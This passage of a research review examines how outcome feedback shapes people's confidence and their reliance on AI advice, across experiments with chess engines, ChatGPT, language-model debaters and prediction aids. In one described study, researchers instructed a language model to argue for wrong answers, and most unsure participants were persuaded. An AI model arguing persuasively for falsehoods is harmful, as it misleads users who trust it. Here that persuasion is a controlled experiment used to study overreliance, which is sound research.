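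Feedback kept people's self-confidence from moving as close to the AI's confidence, and most people were better calibrated when the two stayed further apart, so feedback probably protected most people's calibration. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not report a comparison of calibration error with and without feedback.

### Knowing which answers to be sure of

Better evidence that feedback can make people's confidence a better guide to whether they are right comes from a task in which the AI gives no advice. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants saw pairs of texts, picked the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Only some participants learned after each pair whether they had been right.

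Average confidence was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But the groups differed in which answers they were confident about. Without feedback, more confident answers were more often wrong, and people who were completely certain did worse than a coin toss. With feedback, people who were completely certain were right much more often. An experimenter who looked only at average confidence, as Wiczorek and Meyer did, would have concluded that feedback had no effect.

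It is less clear that confidence became a good guide to accuracy. In the statistical model, people without feedback were less accurate the more confident they were, but with feedback, confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. The safest conclusion is that feedback stopped confidence from being misleading.

People may also have learned more about the texts than about themselves. Someone who is wrongly convinced that a certain style is a sign of AI writing will be most confident about the pairs she gets wrong. Feedback can show her that this belief is false, and her confidence then misleads her less because she knows the task better. Such knowledge would be just as valuable to a doctor working with an AI, but it probably wouldn't carry over to a different kind of case, where she may have other mistaken beliefs.

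A second experiment found no improvement from a different intervention. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Some had worked without AI, some with a language model alone, and others with a language model plus a reward for effort, what the paper calls metacognitive feedback, or both. The feedback was meant to stop people from handing too much of their thinking to the model. It did not make their predictions reliably more accurate. People in every group could already give somewhat higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and the feedback did not make them better at this.

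On average, every group in that experiment expected a lower score than it got. People underestimated themselves by 0.93 questions out of six without AI and by 0.53 with AI alone, but the difference between the two groups could easily have arisen by chance. So people who work with AI don't always overrate themselves, and feedback that only lowered confidence would have made these people's predictions worse.

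### Confidence that follows results

If confidence depends on recent results, people should become less sure of themselves when the AI gets worse, because they will make more mistakes with it. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this with chess in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. They asked 100 people to find the best move in each of 30 positions, and published the data as *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022). The participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and got feedback on it, then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Partway through, without warning, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

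As Li and colleagues summarize the results, good feedback raised people's self-confidence and bad feedback lowered it. Self-confidence also fell when the AI performed badly, because people then made more mistakes with it. This is the clearest case of confidence following results, and it made people judge themselves less accurately, since their own chess ability had presumably not changed.

Chong and colleagues found that whether people accepted an AI's suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. People often blamed themselves for failures the AI had caused. A person who accepts a bad suggestion takes the poor result as evidence against herself, becomes less confident, and is then more likely to accept the next suggestion. Bad suggestions can therefore make someone rely more on an AI, even though she gets feedback after every decision.

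The kind of feedback may be partly responsible. Choosing a chess move is not a yes/no question, so the outcome of one move doesn't show how good the other was. A player who follows the AI instead of playing her own move and gets a bad result learns that the AI was wrong, but not whether her own move would have been better. If she rejects the AI's move and does badly, she doesn't learn whether the AI was right. Clinicians often face the same problem when choosing between treatments. By contrast, Li and colleagues gave participants separate feedback on their own answer and the AI's.

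Chong also ran a companion study on the design of trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that the designers' self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy at first, but fell when that accuracy changed, even if the AI got better. Since worse results cannot explain a fall after the AI improved, perhaps designers compared themselves with the better AI, or the sudden change made them doubt their understanding of the task. Whether designers accepted the AI's suggestions also depended on their confidence in it, unlike in chess.

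Holland and Neyedli (2025) found a very different result in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. In their study, 80 people recruited online judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with the colors split 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer for each image. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images for one group, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After every image, participants saw the true answer and whether they had been right. Every ten images, they rated how far they could trust the system and how confident they were in their own abilities.

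People's results rose and fell with the assistant's accuracy, but their self-confidence did not change. Holland and Neyedli had expected it to change early on, as people learned how good they were, and then settle. Trust in the assistant did not change either. People who started with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout than other participants did, even after it had become no better than chance.

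Flat self-confidence could be a sign of good judgment. The assistant's accuracy changed, but people's own ability to compare colors probably did not, and the true answers made it easy to see when the assistant had failed. Someone who understood this would have kept their self-confidence constant but changed their trust in the assistant a great deal. Trust didn't change, however, so people may have stopped thinking about the ratings, which they gave 30 times. Holland and Neyedli suspect that people became complacent, forming an early impression of the assistant and then paying too little attention to how it performed. We can't tell whether self-confidence stayed flat for a good reason or a bad one, because the experiment didn't measure how well participants did without the assistant.

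Self-confidence fell among the chess players when their AI got worse, but not among the color judges. One possible reason is that Holland and Neyedli asked about people's abilities, and answers to that kind of question tend to be stable. Another is that people can tell who was wrong when they see the true answer to a color question, while feedback on a chess move leaves more room for them to blame themselves. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these matters.

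Both experiments gave every participant feedback, so neither can show what effect the feedback had. Holland and Neyedli suggest that it stabilized trust, because trust had fallen in earlier experiments without feedback. But other differences between the experiments could explain this. The chess experiment shows that people respond to feedback, but not whether they would judge themselves better or worse without it. Without feedback, they might have avoided the vicious cycle, or they might never have noticed that the AI was failing.

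Long experience with feedback doesn't guarantee accurate confidence either. Tournament chess players have a public rating that changes after each match, which gives them precise evidence of their skill. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence*, a study of 3,388 players in 22 countries found that many were still overconfident. The title of the study, by Heck and colleagues, is cited in Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* and describes overconfidence as persisting despite "years of accurate, precise, public, and continuous feedback". These players were not working with an AI, and players without ratings might be even more overconfident. But the result counts against the idea that people will judge themselves accurately given enough information about their results.

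### People who never hear the outcome

The most widely discussed evidence on AI and self-assessment comes from people who got no feedback. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. Participants in the AI groups had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved, without having learned which answers were right.

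The first study compared the scores of 246 participants, all working with AI, with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it in an earlier study. The second had 452 participants and its own group without AI. It also promised extra pay for accurate estimates, to rule out the possibility that people had not tried to judge themselves well.

| | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
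|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

With AI, people solved about three and a half more problems and overestimated their scores by about four. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimation to AI, but in its second study, people without AI overestimated their scores just as much. In the first study, AI users tended more strongly to overestimate, but they were compared with an earlier sample that other researchers had tested for another study. The second study's comparison is better because both groups came from the same experiment. AI raised people's scores without making them better at judging those scores, and there is little sign that it made them worse.

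The results for people's confidence in single answers were similar. Fernandes and colleagues measured how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing which answers were right would give 50%, and always knowing would give 100%. In the second study, the figure was 62% for people with AI and 61% for people without it, so both groups had only a slight idea of which answers were right.

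The AI users may have overestimated their scores in large part because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the first study, they thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17 or 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. Most of them said they had relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and believes that ChatGPT is right nearly 90% of the time will expect a score of nearly 18, which is too high even if she judges her own skill at logic accurately. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overrated their scores somewhat more.

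#### The Dunning–Kruger interpretation

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst on a task overrate themselves most, while the best tend to underrate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared when people used AI. They based this on a statistical model that separates two sources of error in people's estimates of their own performance. Bias makes everyone's estimate too high by a similar amount, and noise makes estimates reflect skill only weakly. The model produces a Dunning–Kruger effect when there is bias and the noise value is above 1. In the second study, the noise value was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and 1.13 could not be distinguished from 1.

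The raw scores look less clear. In both studies, the lowest-scoring AI users still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring ones. In the first study, the bottom group solved 10.8 problems and estimated 15.3, while the top group solved 16 and estimated 17.7. AI also brought people's scores closer together, with many around 14, so their estimates had smaller differences in performance to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues warn that the AI may have made people about equally skilled and equally unaware of how they did, which would not be an improvement in self-knowledge.

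*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI changes the relationship between how well people do and how well they think they do, and criticizes accounts that treat this as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper's description fits the results better. When an AI produces much of the answer, a person's sense of how the work went is a less reliable guide to whether it is right, regardless of her skill at the task.

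#### What the missing comparison leaves open

Fernandes and colleagues had no group that received feedback, so this doesn't show that people overrated themselves because they lacked it. They may have done so because the problems were hard. Wiczorek and Meyer note that people overestimate their performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and without AI people got fewer than half of these problems right. Adding feedback after every problem would not have answered the question, because participants could then have counted their correct answers. A proper test would give only some people feedback on one set of problems, then compare how accurately the two groups judged their performance on a second set without feedback.

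The same caution applies to other evidence that AI makes people more confident. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely were 7.7 points more confident in their final decisions than students who worked alone. The increase was 3.9 points for students who combined ChatGPT with reflection. Among the students who had AI, the more confident ones tended to have accepted more of its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.29). Because the experiment compared kinds of support, it shows that AI help can raise confidence, but not whether learning the outcome would lower it again.

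Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. An AI that agrees with people can make them more confident when outcomes are hidden. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people became more confident in their own creative ability when they saw work they believed was made by an AI than when they believed it was made by another person. They attribute this to social comparison, in which people judge their own ability by comparing themselves with others.

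Unsure people may seek advice, and advice may change how sure people are, so it is also hard to tell which comes first. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) addresses this with two studies in which people wrote plans for events. In the first, 200 participants could ask a generative AI for advice. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants received advice, so a difference in confidence afterwards could not be due to less confident people having asked for it. But a plan for an event is not simply right or wrong, so people's confidence cannot be compared with their share of correct answers. Any feedback on the plan would be someone's opinion of it or news of how the event went, which depends on much besides the plan.

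## Experiments on reliance: following or rejecting AI when outcomes are hidden

Finding out how their decisions turned out may change whether people follow an AI, as well as how they rate their own competence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. People discussed questions with a language model that sometimes argued for the wrong answer.

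The procedure was much the same each time. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, choosing between two answers and saying how sure they were. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9. The researchers picked questions that people find hard, and participants got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes each.

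The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, always wrong, or right half the time, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

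| Participant's view before the last conversation | Model's record until then | Switched, with feedback | Switched, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Sure, and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The figures for unsure participants come from 123 students who got feedback and 128 who took part at a different time and got none. The figures for sure participants come from 203 students in a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the model gave up a right answer.

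Without feedback, students followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four about as often as one that had been right every time, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, they followed the model with the good record far more often. But even then, 61% of the unsure students followed the model that had always been wrong, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

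The 67% does not show good judgment, at least on that question, because all of these students gave up a right answer. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Following the model may still have been reasonable. After four conversations, these students knew that it had been right every time and that they had been wrong twice. They had been wrong twice because the researchers deliberately included two of the students' most confident mistakes. Someone with that evidence should probably trust the model over her own feeling of certainty.

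The design also helps to explain why students without feedback could not tell the models apart. Every model, whether right or wrong, agreed with a student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two. Students' own answers to these questions were no better than chance, so counting agreements could not help them. At work, a reasonably competent person would disagree with an always-wrong AI most of the time and would probably notice. The result applies best to tasks where people are confident but do little better than chance.

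Students who got no feedback could judge the model's reliability only from its arguments, and to some extent they did. Among these 128 students, those who disagreed with the model in the first four conversations switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Students also said afterward that the always-right model had made fewer errors. But they followed both models about 90% of the time on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

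These students all attended one American university, earned nothing extra for right answers, and had five short conversations with the model in one sitting. A model instructed to argue for a falsehood may also be more persuasive when it is wrong than a decision-support system that makes unintended mistakes.

### Drift or uncorrected initial trust

Jones and colleagues saw no drift among the 128 students without feedback, where drift means that someone starts by checking an AI, hears of no errors, and gradually checks less. Many of the students switched to the model's answer in the first conversation, before it had any track record, and their willingness to switch showed no systematic trend after that.

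Reliance did change among students who got feedback. Over the first four conversations, the share who switched answers whenever the model disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35% when the model was always wrong and from 77% to 54% when it was right half the time. The share rose from 80% to 95% when the model was always right.

So missing feedback can do harm even when a person's trust in the AI isn't growing. She forms an impression of the AI before she uses it or soon after she starts, and nothing she sees later corrects it.

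The difference affects how an organization can prevent the problem. If people's reliance drifts over time, a clinic that finds sensible reliance in the first month has to keep measuring it. If their initial trust goes uncorrected, the problem is already there in the first week, and users who start out trusting the AI too much or too little will continue to do so. Correcting their expectations early might then be enough.

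Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose trust rather than gain it. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the third experiment fits less well. Students who were sure of a right answer followed the always-right model 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so seeing that an AI has been right can apparently raise reliance too.

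It is also unclear how much of the high starting level is trust. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly, so they may have trusted it because it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the humans' and used far more mathematics, so participants may instead have found its arguments better.

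Five conversations are too few to show a slow drift. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a longer series, in which 377 American participants each judged 160 photographs of faces over about 40 minutes. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever lies behind the AI's recommendations. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. They received no feedback on the true ages between photographs.

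People responded to the AI in much the same way at the end as at the beginning. Neither the accuracy of their own estimates nor that of their revised estimates showed a trend over the 160 photographs, although the test for the revised estimates came close to significance (p = 0.057). Kovach and colleagues also looked at what people did after the AI had contradicted an estimate they were very sure of and they had barely changed it, which suggests that they thought the AI was wrong. On the next photograph they seemed to follow the AI slightly less, but the effect was close to zero after statistical controls. Since no group received feedback, the experiment can't show whether people would have learned more with feedback.

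Complacency had little chance to develop in either experiment. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in people who were busy with several tasks, but the participants here had only one task and had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The evidence therefore favors uncorrected initial trust over a gradual drift into complacency, but only for people who still judge each case themselves and work for less than an hour. It doesn't show what would happen over a year of daily use if people could accept the AI's answer without thinking about it.

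### Agreement in place of outcomes

The always-right and always-wrong models agreed with the students equally often. At work, AIs differ in how often they agree with their users, and people may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested this with 301 online workers who predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again.

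The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. After making each prediction, participants saw an AI's prediction. The AI gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them in every group. All groups then went through the same ten cases, on which people tend to be unsure, with the same AI predictions. Participants did not learn the outcome of any case.

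People followed the AI more on the last 10 cases if it had agreed with them more on the first 20. The groups with the most and least agreement differed by about half a standard deviation in how often they switched to the AI's answer. They also differed in how accurate, competent and reliable they thought the AI was, although it was equally accurate for both groups. People who had seen more agreement followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

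Pescetelli and Yeung had found a similar pattern with virtual human advisors, so people seem to apply the agreement heuristic to AI as well. Lu and Yin point out that this heuristic leads people to rely too much on an AI that shares their biases and too little on one that would correct those biases.

Summary feedback, shown once, removed the effect in a second experiment with 466 people. The AI agreed with the majority in either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and was right in either 50% or 80% of them. Before the last ten cases, participants saw a screen giving the AI's accuracy so far. After that, they followed the more accurate AI more, and earlier agreement had no reliable effect of its own.

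Among people who learned that the AI was 80% accurate, those who had disagreed with it more even seemed to follow it slightly more, though this difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt themselves. That would be a sensible inference. If a yes/no AI is right 80% of the time, agrees with someone half of the time, and makes errors that are independent of hers, then her own accuracy must be

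(0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 50%

By the same calculation, someone who agreed with the AI 80% of the time would be right in every case. Both would be mistaken here, because the majority's answers were right in 70% of these cases and the researchers had arranged the AI's errors to produce the agreement they wanted. Still, this shows that telling people how accurate an AI is can change their opinion of themselves, sometimes for the worse.

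A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Lu and Yin expected agreement to raise reliance more, and disagreement to lower it more, when people were sure of their own answers. But disagreement on cases where people were sure reduced reliance only if they had also been sure when they agreed.

The more accurate people thought the AI was compared with themselves, the more they relied on it. People who had mostly agreed with the AI on uncertain cases rated its accuracy lower, but they also rated their own lower, so they had no strong reason to prefer their own answers. This supports the idea that self-assessment affects reliance. However, the groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the AI, and the researchers left out 94 of the 402 participants to address this. The remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

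#### When agreement raises confidence but not reliance

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested agreement on cases where people were unsure, and varied whether participants saw outcomes. (Homophily is the tendency to favor those who resemble oneself.) Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. They answered first alone, then again after seeing an AI's estimate. Of 862 people recruited online, 369 failed the attention checks, which left 493.

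The researchers trained two prediction programs that were equally accurate overall but disagreed on some defendants. The programs disagreed on ten of the first 15 cases, so by choosing which prediction to show, the researchers could make the AI agree with the participant in one, five or nine of those ten without inventing any predictions. After each of these cases, half of the participants learned whether the defendant had been rearrested. All participants then completed 15 more cases without learning the outcomes.

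How often people had agreed with the AI hardly changed how much they relied on it. When outcomes were hidden, those who had agreed with it in five cases switched to its answer 9 percentage points more often than those who had agreed in one, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Those who had agreed in nine cases did not rely on it more than those who had agreed in five. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may ignore an AI that nearly always agrees with them because its answers add no new information.

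When people saw no outcomes, agreeing with the AI more often made them more confident in their own ability to predict. Those who had agreed with it in five cases rated their ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had agreed in one. Agreement in nine cases may have added a little more. When people saw outcomes, agreement had no detectable effect on their confidence.

This experiment is direct evidence that hidden outcomes distort self-assessment. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy separate from how often it agreed with participants, so agreement gave participants no reason to think better of their own predictions. When the two programs disagreed, participants were right only 45% of the time, yet they felt more capable if the AI agreed with them. Agreement did not make them noticeably more willing to follow the AI, so people's confidence in themselves and their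 reliance on AI can respond to different things.

The lack of an effect on reliance fits the theory that people weight agreement by confidence, since participants were unsure about these cases. But participants also may not have been adjusting their answers very carefully. Some earned twice as much for correctly predicting a rearrest as for correctly predicting none, and others the reverse, but this had no effect on what they predicted.

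Fogliato and colleagues asked people to commit to a prediction before seeing the AI's, partly because Green and Chen (2019) had noted in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that people predict better this way on the same kind of task. Many workplace systems show their recommendation straight away, so experiments that require a prediction first may make people look more careful than they are at work.

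### When people see the AI fail

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. This well-known finding is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that missing outcomes cause bias against automation and feedback prevents it. People who never see outcomes never see the algorithm fail, so they lack this reason to reject it.

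People may form such an aversion partly because they have seen too few cases. Suppose again that a person is right 65% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. After ten cases with full outcomes, there is about a 30% chance that the AI has done no better than she has, including a 15% chance that it has done worse. She would then have some reason to prefer her own judgment, even though the AI is more accurate. After 100 cases, the chance that the AI has done no better is about 1%. Continued feedback should therefore correct an early bad impression, but only if she still looks at the AI's answers after she has stopped following them.

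In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) studied how seeing outcomes affects people's reliance on an AI over ten cases. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each case whether the couple had gone on a second date.

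The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70%, and ends at 55% has moved halfway to it, so their weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its estimate.

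Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations of what the AI does, which much research uses to try to win people's trust, had a smaller effect that was not reliable. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so most of them stood to gain from following it more.

The gain in accuracy was smaller. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced people's errors by 14.6% when they saw neither outcomes nor explanations, and by 18.5% when they saw outcomes. The benefit of feedback was statistically reliable in only one of the two experiments.

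Among people who got no explanation, revising improved the estimate in 57% of cases, with or without feedback. When revising helped, it reduced the error by an average of 43% with feedback and 31% without. When it hurt, it increased the error by 72% with feedback and 62% without. People who saw outcomes moved their estimates further toward the AI's, but they seem to have been no better at choosing when to do so. To choose better, they would have needed to learn which couples the AI misjudged, and ten cases give little chance to learn that.

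Ahn and colleagues also looked at what people did immediately after moving toward the AI's estimate had made their answer worse. They relied on the AI less in the next case, and their error in that case tended to be larger. This happened only among people who saw outcomes. It resembles the aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' title, but feedback still increased reliance over the whole series. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs testing in its own right, but it suggests that an occasional bad experience need not turn people against an AI that usually helps them.

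Feedback lowered reliance in the rearrest experiment. Among people who had agreed with the AI least, final predictions matched the AI's in 66% of later cases if they had seen outcomes earlier and in 76% if they had not. These people had probably seen the AI make many mistakes, because the two programs gave opposite yes/no predictions on those ten cases. Exactly one program was right each time, so the programs were right only half the time on average. Fogliato and colleagues did not report whether relying less made people's final predictions better or worse.

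These results are consistent if people who see outcomes adjust their reliance to how well they see the AI perform. They relied more on the speed-dating AI, which was usually better than they were, and less on the rearrest AI, which often failed in the cases they saw. For the students who talked to language models, seeing outcomes raised or lowered reliance depending on the model. Wiczorek and Meyer's students are an exception, since feedback did not stop them from using an alarm system that was less accurate than they were. The cases people see can also be misleading if they are unusual. The ten rearrest cases were much harder than most, so anyone who judged the AI by them would have underrated it.

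### Which error people make when outcomes are hidden

The students who talked to a language model without feedback relied on it too much, since nearly half of those who were sure of a right answer gave it up after talking to a model that was always wrong. The people who judged ages relied on their AI too little. Kovach and colleagues report that these participants judged about 62% of the faces correctly alone and 66% after seeing the AI's judgment, while the AI was right about 76%. Adopting the AI's judgment every time would have improved their accuracy by more than three times as much. Only 6.6% ended up more accurate than the AI.

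The participants relied too little on the AI even when they were told how accurate it was. The researchers told half of them that it was right about 76% of the time and repeated its success rates for each age group with every photograph. These people revised their estimates in much the same way as the others and were no more accurate. At the end, they estimated that the AI had been right 68% of the time on average, compared with 67% in the group that had received no information. Lu and Yin's participants did respond to a single accuracy figure, but that study compared people who were told 50% with people who were told 80%. The 76% figure may have had little effect because it was close to what participants already believed.

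The form of the advice probably explains more of the difference. The age-judging AI gave only a verdict. When it said "over" to people who were almost certain that someone was under 21, their average estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 rose from about 3% to 32%, a large change, though on average they still leaned toward "under". Jones and colleagues also tested a bare verdict in their third experiment, where some students who were sure of a right answer saw one line stating the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation. Of these students, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Without feedback, the one-line message moved their confidence by about 20 percentage points on average, roughly as much as the age-judging AI moved people who were sure.

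In all four experiments, people also followed the language model more when they were less sure of their own answers. Their confidence was a poor guide to when they should resist. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who rated their expertise in the field higher were somewhat more accurate when they answered alone, but the model persuaded them just as easily.

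When outcomes are hidden, overreliance is most likely if the person is unsure, the AI gives long arguments for its answer, or it has agreed with her on cases where she felt confident. Underreliance is most likely if she is sure but wrong and the AI gives an answer without explaining it. None of these conditions depends much on how accurate the AI is. If a hospital replaced a one-line alert with a chatbot that explains its reasoning, its doctors might go from ignoring good advice to accepting bad advice, even if the chatbot was right exactly as often as the alert.

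## Experiments on training: which kinds of feedback improve self-assessment

In the experiments so far, people who saw outcomes usually relied on an AI differently from people who did not, but they were not always better at judging their own competence. In training, people instead get feedback for a limited time, on cases with known answers, and then work without it. This could help in jobs where outcomes come late or never, if what people learn about themselves lasts after the feedback stops.

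### Why single outcomes teach calibration slowly

Someone who is 70% sure of an answer and hears that it was right still doesn't know whether 70% was the right confidence, because she would also often be right if her real chance were 50% or 90%. If she starts out thinking that her accuracy on such answers is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, one right answer should raise her probability that it is 70% from 50% to only 58%. One wrong answer should lower it to 38%.

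She can learn more from many answers, but collecting them takes time. Suppose she says 80% every time and is right 70% of the time. After ten answers, there is a 38% chance that she has got at least eight right and so has seen no sign of overconfidence. After 100 answers that chance is about 2%, but her observed accuracy will still typically be off by about five points. If she spreads the 100 answers evenly over five levels of confidence, she has only 20 at each level, and the typical error there is about ten points. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), researchers often need 100 or more answers to estimate how badly calibrated one person is. Someone doing this for herself also has to remember how sure she was each time.

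The same paper cites Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and Martin and Mandel (2025) as evidence that outcome feedback doesn't improve calibration. Proper scoring rules, which pay people most for stating the probability they actually believe, don't improve it either. Most calibration training has instead combined teaching by an expert with feedback on each person's own record, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) and Stone and Opel (2000).

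Some of the older evidence is more positive. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reviews both positive and negative findings. Expert bridge players, who find out after every hand whether they made their contract, judged their chances extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. In another study, people looked through the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients and then diagnosed new ones. Those who had seen 240 were more often right but no more confident, so they were better calibrated. This may be because they had learned more about the diseases, rather than because they had become better at judging their own ability.

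Outcome feedback can also make decisions worse. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment in which people guessed from three grades whether a student had made the honor roll. The researchers gave them a rule that was right 70% of the time, and warned some of them that people who try to beat it usually do worse. Most people departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it. They departed from it more when they got feedback. People who see each of the rule's failures may keep looking for a better rule when there isn't one.

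### Showing people their own calibration

If people can't work out their calibration from single outcomes, someone else can calculate it for them. Sieck and Arkes tested whether such feedback makes people more willing to use a good decision aid. Participants played lawyers predicting whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his own life. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of sex before marriage, then made a prediction and stated their confidence in it.

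They could also click a button to see a statistical equation's answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers told them that the equation had been right 77% of the time for the people used to build it, and might do slightly worse with new people. It was right for 74% of the jurors set aside for the experiment. After a training stage, everyone judged 60 more jurors without feedback. The table gives the results for those 60.

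| | Looked at the equation | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no feedback | 43% | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| Experiment 1: outcome feedback | 30% | 65% | 76% | 11 points |
| Experiment 2: outcome feedback | 29% | 67% | 74% | 7 points |
| Experiment 2: outcome feedback and charts | 26% | 67% | 73% | 6 points |
| Experiment 3: no feedback | 48% | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
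| Experiment 3: charts and questions from memory | 68% | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

In the first experiment, showing participants the outcomes for 120 jurors made no reliable difference to any of these figures, but it did lower their estimates, made after the test, of how often they had been right. For cases where they had disagreed with the equation, participants without feedback estimated 61% and those with feedback estimated 49%, although both groups had been right only about a quarter of the time. For cases where they had agreed with the equation, feedback lowered the estimate from 77% to 66%, although they had been right about three-quarters of the time. Feedback therefore made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate, and it left participants' confidence in each new answer as high as before.

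Everyone in the second experiment got outcome feedback, and some participants also got calibration feedback. After training, these participants saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their percentage correct, with separate charts for all their answers, those where they had agreed with the equation, and those where they had disagreed. For each chart, they had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. The calibration feedback had no detectable effect. Sieck and Arkes suspect that participants either attributed their results to an unusually hard set of jurors or ignored the results.

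The third experiment used an enhanced version that was harder to ignore. Training was cut to 60 jurors and included no equation or outcome feedback. Participants looked at the chart and then had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, whether they were over- or underconfident, which way they should adjust their confidence, and by how much. They could go back to the chart, but could not continue until every entry was right.

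After this training, participants looked at the equation for 68% of the jurors instead of 48%, and gave the same answer as the equation 87% of the time instead of 78%. Their overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6, but only because they were right more often; their stated confidence was the same as that of untrained participants. In a separate check without the equation, the same exercise lowered confidence from about 75% to 71% and barely changed accuracy. Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not fall with the equation present, because it displayed an average confidence of 75% that people could adopt.

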